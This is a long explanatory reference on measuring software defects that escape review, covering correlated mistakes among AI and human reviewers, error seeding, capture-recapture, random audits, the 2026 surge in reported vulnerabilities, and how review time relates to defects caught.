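Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations for why different programmers' code contains the same mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or programmers may also make many individual mistakes that compilers and tests catch first, leaving the shared ones.

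In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same kind of model to checks on a single program. The probability that a defect escapes two different checks is the product of their average miss probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how much they tend to miss the same defects. The covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all defects concern timing and half concern calculations. If one check misses 5% of the timing defects and 35% of the calculation defects, and the other does the reverse, each misses 20% overall but only 1.75% escape both, compared with 4% if the checks were independent. Adding a mediocre check can reduce escapes more than adding another excellent one if the mediocre check catches the kinds of defects the others tend to miss.

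### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it might misunderstand a problem in the same way both times. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper arguing that AI agents supersede human inspection, accepts that an author and reviewer from the same model family may tend to miss the same defects. It recommends using several agents, possibly with different models and prompts, and requiring them all to agree before approving a change.

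Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to the same questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A team that follows up on every reviewer's objection won't lose a correct one to a majority vote, but it has to sort out all the false alarms.

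*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, largely by outvoting the occasional very bad program.

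Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which human testers also easily forget.

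These experiments concern authors. Reviewing is a different job, since a reviewer may recognise a mistake that it would have made as the author. The direct evidence on AI reviewers is more limited.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair missed 65 errors. If the two models missed errors independently, multiplying their separate miss rates would predict about 54 (this reference's own calculation), so even reviewers from different companies tended to miss the same errors.

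Much of the apparent benefit of a second model may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the code alone, the author's own model had the best combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms. The scoring may also have given Claude too little credit, because an automatic matcher compared each finding with descriptions in Korean, while many of Claude's reviews were in English.

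The experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests that whether a reviewer fixes a failed draft depends more on the problem's difficulty than on whether the same model wrote the draft. GPT-5.5 failed 33 of the 116 problems. When the models reviewed those drafts without running them, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 and Claude fixed 26. Claude failed 10 problems, and each model fixed 3 of those drafts. If Claude were especially likely to miss its own mistakes, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more of them. But ten drafts is a tiny sample, and a reviewer that rewrites a program may get it right without having spotted the fault.

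Rewriting can also break working programs. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's, so its review reduced the number of correct programs from 106 to 96. If the reviewer only comments, the author can ignore bad advice.

To estimate how many defects escape every check, a team should run its tests, analysers and AI reviewers on the same set of known defects and count those that all of them miss. It should not multiply their published miss rates, because that assumes each check misses defects independently of the others. The team should count serious defects separately, because Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but found no additional high-severity defects.

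### Merge rates do not measure defects caught

Data from real projects would be more convincing than planted errors, but most of the available data don't record escaped defects. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests reviewed by people, AI or both. They compared outcomes for the 2,456 that had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer.

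| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 281 | 45.2% |
| Both, mostly AI | 117 | 63.2% |
| Both, equally | 604 | 61.1% |
| Both, mostly people | 278 | 68.0% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% |

The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them. They may well be right, but merge rates don't show it. A reviewer who finds a serious defect can lower the merge rate by causing the author to abandon the change, while one who misses every defect doesn't lower it. The groups of pull requests probably also differed to begin with. Some may have had only AI comments because no maintainer cared enough to look at them, and those were unlikely to be merged whatever the AI reviewer wrote.

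Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the AI comments on the 98 AI-only pull requests that authors or maintainers closed without merging. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantive problem, judging by keywords and manual checks. They suggest that this noise contributed to the pull requests being abandoned. But they didn't do the same count for the pull requests that succeeded, which may have attracted just as much noise. Even a count of useful comments leaves out the defects that drew no comment, whereas Song could count missed errors because he knew where the errors were.

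## Estimating defects that nobody has found

Both the numerator and the denominator of the escape share include defects that nobody knows about, so a team's records supply only an observed version:

observed escape share = escapes found so far / all defects found so far

The invented team in the background section knew of 90 defects, 15 of them escapes, so its observed share is 17%, against a true share of 25%. Any unknown defect in released code is an escape, so leaving these out usually makes the share too low. (It can come out too high if the team doesn't log the defects it catches early, or counts mistaken bug reports as escapes.)

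The newest code has the largest shortfall. Suppose a team releases a batch of code at the end of every year. Each batch starts with 1,000 defects, of which 200 escape, and users find a quarter of the remaining escapes each year. At the end of 2026, the records of this hypothetical team would look like this:

| Code released at the end of | Escapes found so far | Observed escape share | True escape share |
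|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 137 | 15% | 20% |
| 2023 | 116 | 13% | 20% |
| 2024 | 88 | 10% | 20% |
| 2025 | 50 | 6% | 20% |

The team seems to have cut its escape share by more than half, but the batches differ only in age.

### How long defects stayed hidden in OpenBSD

Real delays can be longer than that. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected the vulnerabilities (defects that an attacker could exploit) reported over the next seven and a half years. They then searched old versions of the code to find when each one first appeared.

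Within four years of the release, people had reported 59 vulnerabilities already present in version 2.3, and by the end of the study they had reported 87. The reported density of that version rose from 5.8 to 8.6 vulnerabilities per million lines, even though its developers had finished it before the study began.

The median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years. This is a minimum because the data include only vulnerabilities found by November 2005, and any found later would have had longer lifetimes.

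Only 5 of the 87 were found in the roughly six months before the next version. If the developers had stopped counting after 90 days, as Jones did, they would have recorded at most 5 escapes, or 6% of those eventually known. Security flaws are probably an extreme case, though. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, notes a common belief that they are harder to find than ordinary bugs, which often cause obvious failures in normal use. Ninety days may be long enough to find most bugs that cause crashes.

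To compare versions fairly, Ozment and Schechter counted the vulnerabilities reported within four years of each release and left out versions less than four years old. A team can do the same by grouping code released in the same period into cohorts and counting each cohort's escapes over the same follow-up window, a fixed period after release. A longer window captures more escapes but delays the result. With a four-year window, a team would have no result for code released in 2026 until 2030. It could report results at 90 days, one year and four years, as long as it compares each figure only with those of older cohorts at the same age.

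### Equal windows are not enough

People also search some code much harder than other code. By the end of the study, the code added or changed in OpenBSD 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, almost four times the density of version 2.3. The additions included OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter suggest that security code attracts people who hunt for vulnerabilities. The higher density may therefore mean that the new code was worse, or only that more people examined it.

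Vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. *Software Security Growth Modeling* (Ozment, 2005) ran into this problem when it used statistical models to estimate how many vulnerabilities remained in OpenBSD 2.2. The most accurate model estimated that people had found 58.4% of the vulnerabilities after four and a half years. But another test couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case the models would have had no basis for estimating a total.

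The models estimate the number of remaining defects from how quickly discoveries slow down, which assumes that search effort is constant. Ozment thought that many more people were searching in 2002 than in 1997. A steady rate of discovery could therefore mean that plenty of vulnerabilities remained, or that a growing number of people were searching for a shrinking number of vulnerabilities. He called his results inconclusive.

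With more years of data, Ozment and Schechter did find a slowdown. People reported 58 of version 2.3's vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Only one of seven models fitted acceptably, and it estimated that 67.6% of the vulnerabilities had been found. That implies a total of about 129, with about 42 still unknown (this reference's own calculation). This estimate also depends on steady search effort.

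Comparing cohorts requires equal follow-up windows and comparable search effort. A team can at least log the hours its members spend looking for defects after release, the money it spends on AI searches, and the number of users. Ozment suggested that even a relative measure would help, such as knowing that twice as many people were searching in one year as in another.

### Planting known defects

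A team that doesn't want to wait years can add defects to its code on purpose and count how many the checks miss. Programmers have called this bebugging or error seeding since the 1970s. In an invented example, someone outside the review plants 50 defects in a set of changes, and the usual checks find 40 of them, along with 120 real defects.

share of planted defects found = 40 / 50 = 80%

estimated real defects = 120 / 0.80 = 150

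estimated escapes = 150 − 120 = 30

The estimated escape share is 30 of 150, or 20%, and the team has this estimate before release. The team must also remove the other 10 planted defects.

The estimate assumes that the checks find planted defects as easily as real ones. Gerald Weinberg, who described the technique in 1970, borrowed it from an air-defence system that used artificial events to keep radar operators alert. He conceded that nobody could simulate bugs as realistically as aircraft. A reversed comparison or a missing check is easy to plant, but it is much harder to plant a plausible misunderstanding of what a customer wanted, which may be the kind of defect that escapes most often. If the checks in the example find only 60% of real defects, there were 200 real defects and 80 escaped, not 30.

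Undoing old bug fixes is one way to get more realistic defects, because it restores real ones. But somebody found all of these defects, so as a group they may still be easier to find than those nobody has found. If the code is public, the fixes may also be in an AI reviewer's training data.

The estimate is also imprecise when few defects are planted. If the checks find 40 of 50 planted defects, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The estimated number of escaped defects then ranges from about 15 to 59, even if the planted defects are perfectly realistic.

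### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the number of defects without adding artificial ones. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs in a pond. Someone catches and marks some frogs, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If half of the marked frogs turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the frogs.

Two reviewers search the same code separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 60 defects, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects, so 50 is probably about half of the total.

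estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

found by at least one reviewer = 60 + 50 − 30 = 80

estimated still unknown = 100 − 80 = 20

Geer recommends a corrected formula that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 99, so the correction hardly matters. The correction matters more when the overlap is small, and the simple formula gives no answer if the lists have nothing in common.

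The method assumes that marking a frog doesn't change its behavior, that the marked frogs mix with the rest, that every frog is equally easy to catch, and that the population stays the same. In software, the reviewers must examine the same version without seeing each other's findings, and every defect must be equally easy to find, which is almost never the case.

Suppose the code also contains 50 defects that neither reviewer could recognise. The reviewers still find 60 and 50, with 30 in common, and calculate a total of 100. The real total is 150, so 70 defects remain rather than the estimated 20.

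The estimate can be badly wrong even if reviewers could have found any of the defects. In the previous section's example of easy and hard defects, two checks each missed 20% of all defects, and 13% escaped both. With 1,000 defects, each check would find 800, and about 730 would be on both lists. The formula would then estimate a total of 877. Together the checks would find 870, so the team would believe that only 7 defects remained when there were actually 130. The estimate is too low because both checks found nearly all the easy defects, which made the overlap large.

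The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one reviewer looks mostly for security flaws and the other for calculation errors, so their lists have little in common, or when two reports describe one defect in different words and nobody matches them. It is probably more common for reviewers to miss the same defects, especially if they are similar AI models, so a capture-recapture estimate is best read as a rough minimum.

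Geer also describes removal-capture, which needs only one searcher. A team searches for a fixed time, removes what it finds, then searches again for the same time. If the first search finds 60 defects and the second finds 30, each search seems to find half of what is there, which implies 120 defects at the start and 30 left. An AI reviewer with a fixed budget suits this method because its effort is easy to repeat. But the easy defects are again found first, so later searches find a smaller share of what remains and the estimate is again too low.

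### Auditing a random sample

The third method is to search a random sample of released code much harder than usual. Suppose a team releases 300,000 lines after its checks have found 1,200 defects. Auditors then choose 15,000 of those lines (5%) at random and spend several weeks searching them with every tool they have. They find 12 escaped defects.

estimated escapes = 12 / 0.05 = 240

estimated escape share = 240 / (1,200 + 240) = 17%

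The auditors should examine the code as it stood on the day of release, because they would otherwise miss escaped defects that users have already reported and the team has fixed. With only 12 defects in the sample, the true escape share could be between about 9% and 26% from sampling error alone. The range is wider if defects cluster in a few files.

This calculation assumes that the auditors find every defect, but they will miss some. The team can partly correct for this by planting defects in the audited code. If the auditors find 8 of 10 planted defects, the team can estimate that the sample contained about 15 real defects, not just the 12 that the auditors found. Auditing a sample is also a poor way to look for rare catastrophic defects, since a single one has only a 5% chance of being in the sampled lines.

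The choice of sample matters as much as the depth of the search. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that the company's models had reported 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. The process gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed findings may not resemble the rest. Applying the 94.2% rate to the whole list gives almost 36,000 real vulnerabilities, a total that may therefore be wrong.

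Daniel Stenberg's experience suggests that they don't, or at least that maintainers apply a different standard. He maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he received 45 reports from Anthropic, and that 19 of the first 34 he assessed weren't vulnerabilities. The 94.2% includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. The 34 reports also come from a single project and aren't a random sample.

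Audits have an advantage over users' bug reports for tracking trends, because a team can search an old release and a new one with equal effort, using the same tools for the same number of hours.

### What the surge of 2026 measured

Search effort changed more suddenly in 2026 than at any time during the OpenBSD study. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures is the main public catalogue of security flaws, and each entry is called a CVE. The table uses monthly counts from *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from the AI research group Epoch AI.

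| CVEs published | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 |
| January to November | 42,369 | 106,057 |

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year update in which FIRST, an association of security response teams, raised its forecast for the year to roughly 66,000 CVEs. The actual total passed that number in September.

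Microsoft's figures rose even more steeply. It fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 updates, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits large language models with finding so many.

These counts can't show whether AI-written code is full of security flaws. Epoch AI's figures date each flaw by when it was published rather than when it was found, and neither date shows when it entered the code. Anthropic reports that many of the vulnerabilities found by its Claude Mythos Preview model were ten or twenty years old, so people must have written them. The oldest, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, but nobody reported it.

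Better searching probably explains much of the surge. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Epoch AI analysed the surge up to June and thought that greater interest in finding bugs might also explain part of it.

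Some of the growth in CVE counts came from record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that two large cataloguers, GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck, had expanded their work and added old records. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that publication had recently accelerated by a measurable amount at only 24 of the 100 organisations that publish the most CVEs. Some of the others had been speeding up since they started publishing.

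Fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic's dashboard showed that maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in the public ledger on the same site. Poireault reports that 4,866 had been reported but not yet marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, argues that Anthropic's figures don't support part of VulnCheck's criticism. It also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own software.

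Researchers who find old defects by looking for their fixes, as Cotroneo and colleagues did, will miss thousands of known escaped defects until maintainers fix them.

### Old escapes that look like new failures

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single team usually learns of about 40 escapes a year. In 2026 it starts using AI to write most of its code and also runs a new AI bug-finder over everything it has ever released, and it learns of 240 escapes that year. A manager who plots escapes by date of discovery will see a sixfold rise in the year the team adopted AI coding, and may wrongly conclude that review has collapsed.

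The team traces each defect to the change that introduced it and finds 220 in code that people wrote before 2026 and only 20 in the new code. The 220 defects escaped years ago, so the team's old estimates of its escape share were too low. The low count in the new code doesn't show that the code is good, since it has had little time to fail.

Dating escapes by when they entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did, fixes only part of the problem. Suppose two cohorts each have 1,000 defects, the checks catch 800 in each, and the team follows each cohort for one year. Ordinary users find 50 of the older cohort's 200 escapes, while users and a new bug-finder together find 120 of the newer cohort's 200. The observed escape share rises from 6% (50 of 850 known defects) to 13% (120 of 920), even though the checks performed equally well.

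For a fair comparison, the team can also run the new bug-finder on an archived copy of the older cohort, exactly as it was at release. It should then count only the defects the bug-finder finds in each cohort. The team must also keep the bug-finder out of its pre-release checks, or at least record what it caught there. A bug-finder that has already searched the new code will find little the second time, which could make the new code look better than it is.

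### Sparse or dense

Security experts have long argued about how many flaws are left to find. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) frame this as a question of whether bugs are sparse or dense. Removing one bug improves a program that has six, but makes no practical difference to one that has 6,000.

The number of escaped defects a team has found doesn't show how many exist. If a team finds 500 and the reports are genuine, at least 500 defects got past its checks, but the total could be 600 or 60,000. If it is 60,000, the number found depends almost entirely on search effort, so twice as much searching will find roughly twice as many. If it is 600, even an enormous search can find only 100 more. The count is therefore a better guide to quality when defects are sparse than when they are dense.

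Repeated discoveries are more informative, because if separate searchers keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few left of the kind they can find. VulnCheck describes one such overlap in OpenSSL, where another group, AISLE, found a vulnerability and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. A single overlap is weak evidence about the density of flaws. So are the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates aren't a sign, as VulnCheck thought, that other people were finding the flaws first. Similar models searching the same code would probably find the same flaws repeatedly, even if there were many others they couldn't detect.

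A slowdown in discoveries is also hard to interpret. The number of new CVEs rose by only about 1% between October and November 2026, after months of rapid growth. Searchers may have started to run out of flaws that current tools can find. Or the people who confirm and publish the reports may have reached their limit, since by early October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by hand.

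## How review time affects the number of defects caught

Limited human attention also restricts how many defects a team can find before release. The full escape share means little unless the amount of human review is stated, so a team needs to know how many more defects reviewers catch when they read for longer. The most direct evidence comes from three studies of human-written code, published between 1999 and 2009.

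Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent centre in Nuremberg that developed optical networking equipment. The reviews covered specifications (145), designs (94) and code (101). Reviewers first worked alone to find defects (the "preparation" phase), then met to log them. The medians for code reviews were 1,450 lines, 8 person-hours and 14 defects, or roughly 5.5 person-hours per thousand lines.

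The researchers tested whether preparation time or code size had more effect on the number of defects a review found. Size could matter directly, because more code contains more defects, or indirectly, because reviewers spend longer on it. The researchers separated these effects with path analysis, a set of linked regressions.

| Type of review | Effect of preparation time on defects found | Direct effect of size on defects found | Effect of size on preparation time |
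|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Designs | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Code | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.29 |

For code, a rise of one standard deviation in preparation time went with a rise of 0.56 standard deviations in defects found, holding size constant. The researchers took logarithms of all the quantities first.

The weak effect of size is a bit surprising, since twice as much code should contain roughly twice as many defects. Reviewers probably found a smaller share of the defects in larger pieces because they didn't spend much longer reviewing them.

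Returns also diminished. The researchers modelled the number of defects found as a power law:

defects found = α × (preparation time)^β, with β between 0 and 1

If β were 0.5, reviewers would need four times as many hours to find twice as many defects. The 0.56 in the table is not β, so it doesn't show what doubling the hours would achieve. Laitenberger and colleagues chose the power law because they expected diminishing returns. They suggest that reviewers get tired, that deadlines cut preparation short, and that the defects left until last are harder to find. They accept that other models might fit as well.

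Nobody at Lucent knew how many defects the reviewers had missed. Bad code might also have led reviewers to spend more hours and find more defects, in which case the coefficient of 0.56 overstates the effect of extra hours.

### Reading speed

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, measured the share of defects that reviews removed, which is closer to what is needed to calculate the escape share. Their two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs by developers who reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share removed even after they allowed for differences in the developers' ability. Developers who reviewed at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or slower (at least 5 hours per thousand lines) found more than half of the defects in their code.

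The third study comes from Smart Bear Software, which sells a code review tool. In 2006 the company analysed ten months of reviews by 50 Cisco developers who used the tool. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results from 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, which means spending less than about 2 to 2.5 hours per thousand lines. The article concludes that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

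The Cisco analysis treats defects found per thousand lines as a measure of review quality. But a low number can also mean the code was good, and reviewers may sensibly read simple code faster. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the code beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and decided on the first explanation, but they couldn't have distinguished between the two from the defect counts alone.

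All three studies predate AI-written code, so they are evidence for the general shape of the relationship between review time and defects found, but not for current numbers.

### A curve for review time

In this reference's own model, human reading is the only check, and each hour of reading finds the same fraction of the findable defects that remain.

share missed after h hours per thousand lines = u + (1 − u) × exp(−kh)

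Here u is the share of defects that no amount of reading would reveal, and k is how fast reading finds the others. Laitenberger and colleagues reason similarly about adding reviewers. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting a defect, two have a 64% chance and three have 78%, so each extra reviewer adds less.

With u = 5% and k = 0.5, reviewers miss 40% of defects after 2 hours, 18% after 4, and 7% after 8. Of every 100 defects, they catch 60 in the first two hours, 22 in the next two, and only 11 in the next four.

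These values are probably optimistic. At 5 hours per thousand lines, the curve predicts that reviewers catch 87% of defects, whereas Kemerer and Paulk report only "more than half". If the true figure were 55%, k could be 0.17 with u still at 5%, or 0.5 with u at 40%. More review time would catch many more defects in the first case but very few in the second, and we can't tell which is right from results at a single review speed.

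A team can estimate u and k separately by testing two review times. Suppose one group reads code with planted defects for 2 hours per thousand lines and misses 40% of the defects, while a similar group reads the same code for 4 hours per thousand lines and misses 18%. Reviewers found 60% of the defects in the first two hours and another 22% in the next two.

findable defects that survive two hours = 22 / 60 = 0.37 = exp(−2k), so k = 0.5

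u = (0.40 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 5%

This estimate of u is sensitive to small changes in the miss rate. If the second group had missed 22% instead of 18%, the same calculation would give a u of 14%. A useful estimate would require many realistic planted defects.

Most teams also run automatic checks before anyone reads the code. If those checks leave 40% of all defects, including 5% that are undetectable, people can find the other 35%. The total share of defects that escape after 4 hours of review would then be 5% + 35% × exp(−2), or about 10%. The real share would probably be higher, because the defects left for people tend to be the hard ones. For the same reason, k is likely to fall as people keep reading, so the real curve flattens sooner than this one.

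### Slower to find, or impossible to find

The model is mainly useful for separating two ways review can get worse. The table shows the share of defects missed when either k or u changes.

| Hours per thousand lines | u = 5%, k = 0.5 | k falls to 0.25 | u rises to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 63% | 46% |
| 4 | 18% | 40% | 27% |
| 8 | 7% | 18% | 17% |
| 16 | 5% | 7% | 15% |

When k falls, reviewers need longer to find the same defects, perhaps because the code is harder to follow or the reviewers are less experienced. They can compensate by reading for longer. If k halves, for example, they need 8 hours to find what they used to find in 4. If u rises, reviewers can't find the additional hidden defects however long they read, and only a better check will help. A team that always reviewed for 8 hours per thousand lines would see almost the same result whether k fell or u rose.

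Practitioners' accounts give reasons to expect both changes with AI-written code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to help analyse practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads. A common complaint was that nobody can explain why AI-written code is the way it is. Reviewers then have to work out the intent themselves, which takes time and so lowers k. If they can't, they have nothing to judge the code against, and u rises. Practitioners also wrote that polished code makes reviewers less careful. These are opinions, though, and the researchers say their theory still needs to be tested.

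More defects can also escape even if k and u don't change, because reviewers spend less time on each line. If a team that reviews for 4 hours per thousand lines triples its output without adding review time, its rate falls to 1.3 hours per thousand lines. With u = 5% and k = 0.5, the share of defects missed rises from 18% to 54%.

### What the records count as review

A team can use the curve only if it knows how long reviewers spend reading. Meta measures review time in three ways, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). The first, "eyeball time", is the time reviewers spend actively looking at a change in the review tool. The second also includes the time the change spends waiting for review. The third runs from when the author publishes the change until someone closes it, so it also includes the time the author spends making fixes.

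Only the time reviewers spend reading a change measures review effort, but public data usually contain something like elapsed time. A change that waits overnight for a ten-minute read might have an elapsed time of 16 hours. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), a study of Mozilla's Firefox browser, used the time until reviewers accepted a change instead of the time to merge, because time to merge includes delays that reviewers don't cause. The time to acceptance still includes waiting.

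A short elapsed time may mean that nobody read the code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system meant to spare people from reviewing low-risk changes. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and their median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed.

In the survey reported in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), 100 respondents said they spent a median of about three hours a week on review, close to the 3.2 hours in Google's logs. Few people could say how they divided those hours among particular changes, and that breakdown is needed to plot defects caught against review time.

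Comments are easier to count, but a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may write none. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict acceptance, comment counts and time to merge from what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens, such as its size and description. They predicted acceptance well but had only modest success with the other two. They suspect that reviewers' availability and each project's habits matter a great deal. If so, comment counts and time to merge depend on the project as much as on the code.

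Many review comments don't evaluate the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test. The researchers counted most of the rest as human review, but that category includes remarks like "done" and "thanks".

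About 61% of these pull requests had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues counted silent approvals as unreviewed because they could not tell whether a maintainer had spent an hour reading the code or had not read it at all.

The most precise measurements of reading time come from a laboratory study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by an AI tool. Participants looked at the more complex passages for up to 60% longer when they had this label. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to judge thoroughness, hardly changed. So even reading time may not be a perfect measure of how closely people examine code.

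### Conflicting signs in reviews of agents' work

Because these stand-ins measure different things, they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reviews. Agarwal and colleagues analysed practitioners' opinions and the pull request histories of 2,860 GitHub projects. Maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month. In early 2026, the median time to merge was 2 to 3 hours for agents and about 8 hours for people. Half of agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of people's, and fewer of them had more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines.

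The researchers also recorded who took part in reviewing the merged pull requests, averaged across projects.

| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests get less independent review than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, the person who ran it is reviewing their own work, and about 25% of agents' pull requests got an independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is the author, that person counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents rises to about 66%. The first reading seems safer for estimating escaped defects, since someone who asked for the wrong thing may not notice that the agent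 delivered it. But a person who didn't write the code may still spot mistakes that its author would miss.

Other data suggest that agents' work gets more discussion. The 2,275 merged agent pull requests in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* averaged 2.24 comments, compared with 1.54 for the same number by people, even though maintainers merged the agents' pull requests slightly faster. The median was one comment in both groups, so a few heavily discussed pull requests account for most of the difference. The number of comments also varied by agent. OpenAI's Codex drew fewer than people did, and Cognition's Devin drew more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

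The measures can conflict for the same reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months, and compared each person's earlier and later reviews. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could look like greater care. But the approval rate also rose, from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews.

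Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading. They favor habituation as an explanation, in which people stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the agents' code had improved. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

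Rising approval is also surprising because most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the share for people's pull requests. This seems to contradict habituation, but both trends could be real, because projects may have started reviewing more of the agents' work while individual reviewers looked at each change less closely. In that case, total review hours could have risen or fallen.

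*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. Output approached that target after ten months. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, the added pull requests were larger, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Unless reviewers roughly doubled the hours they spent reviewing, they must have spent less time on each pull request.

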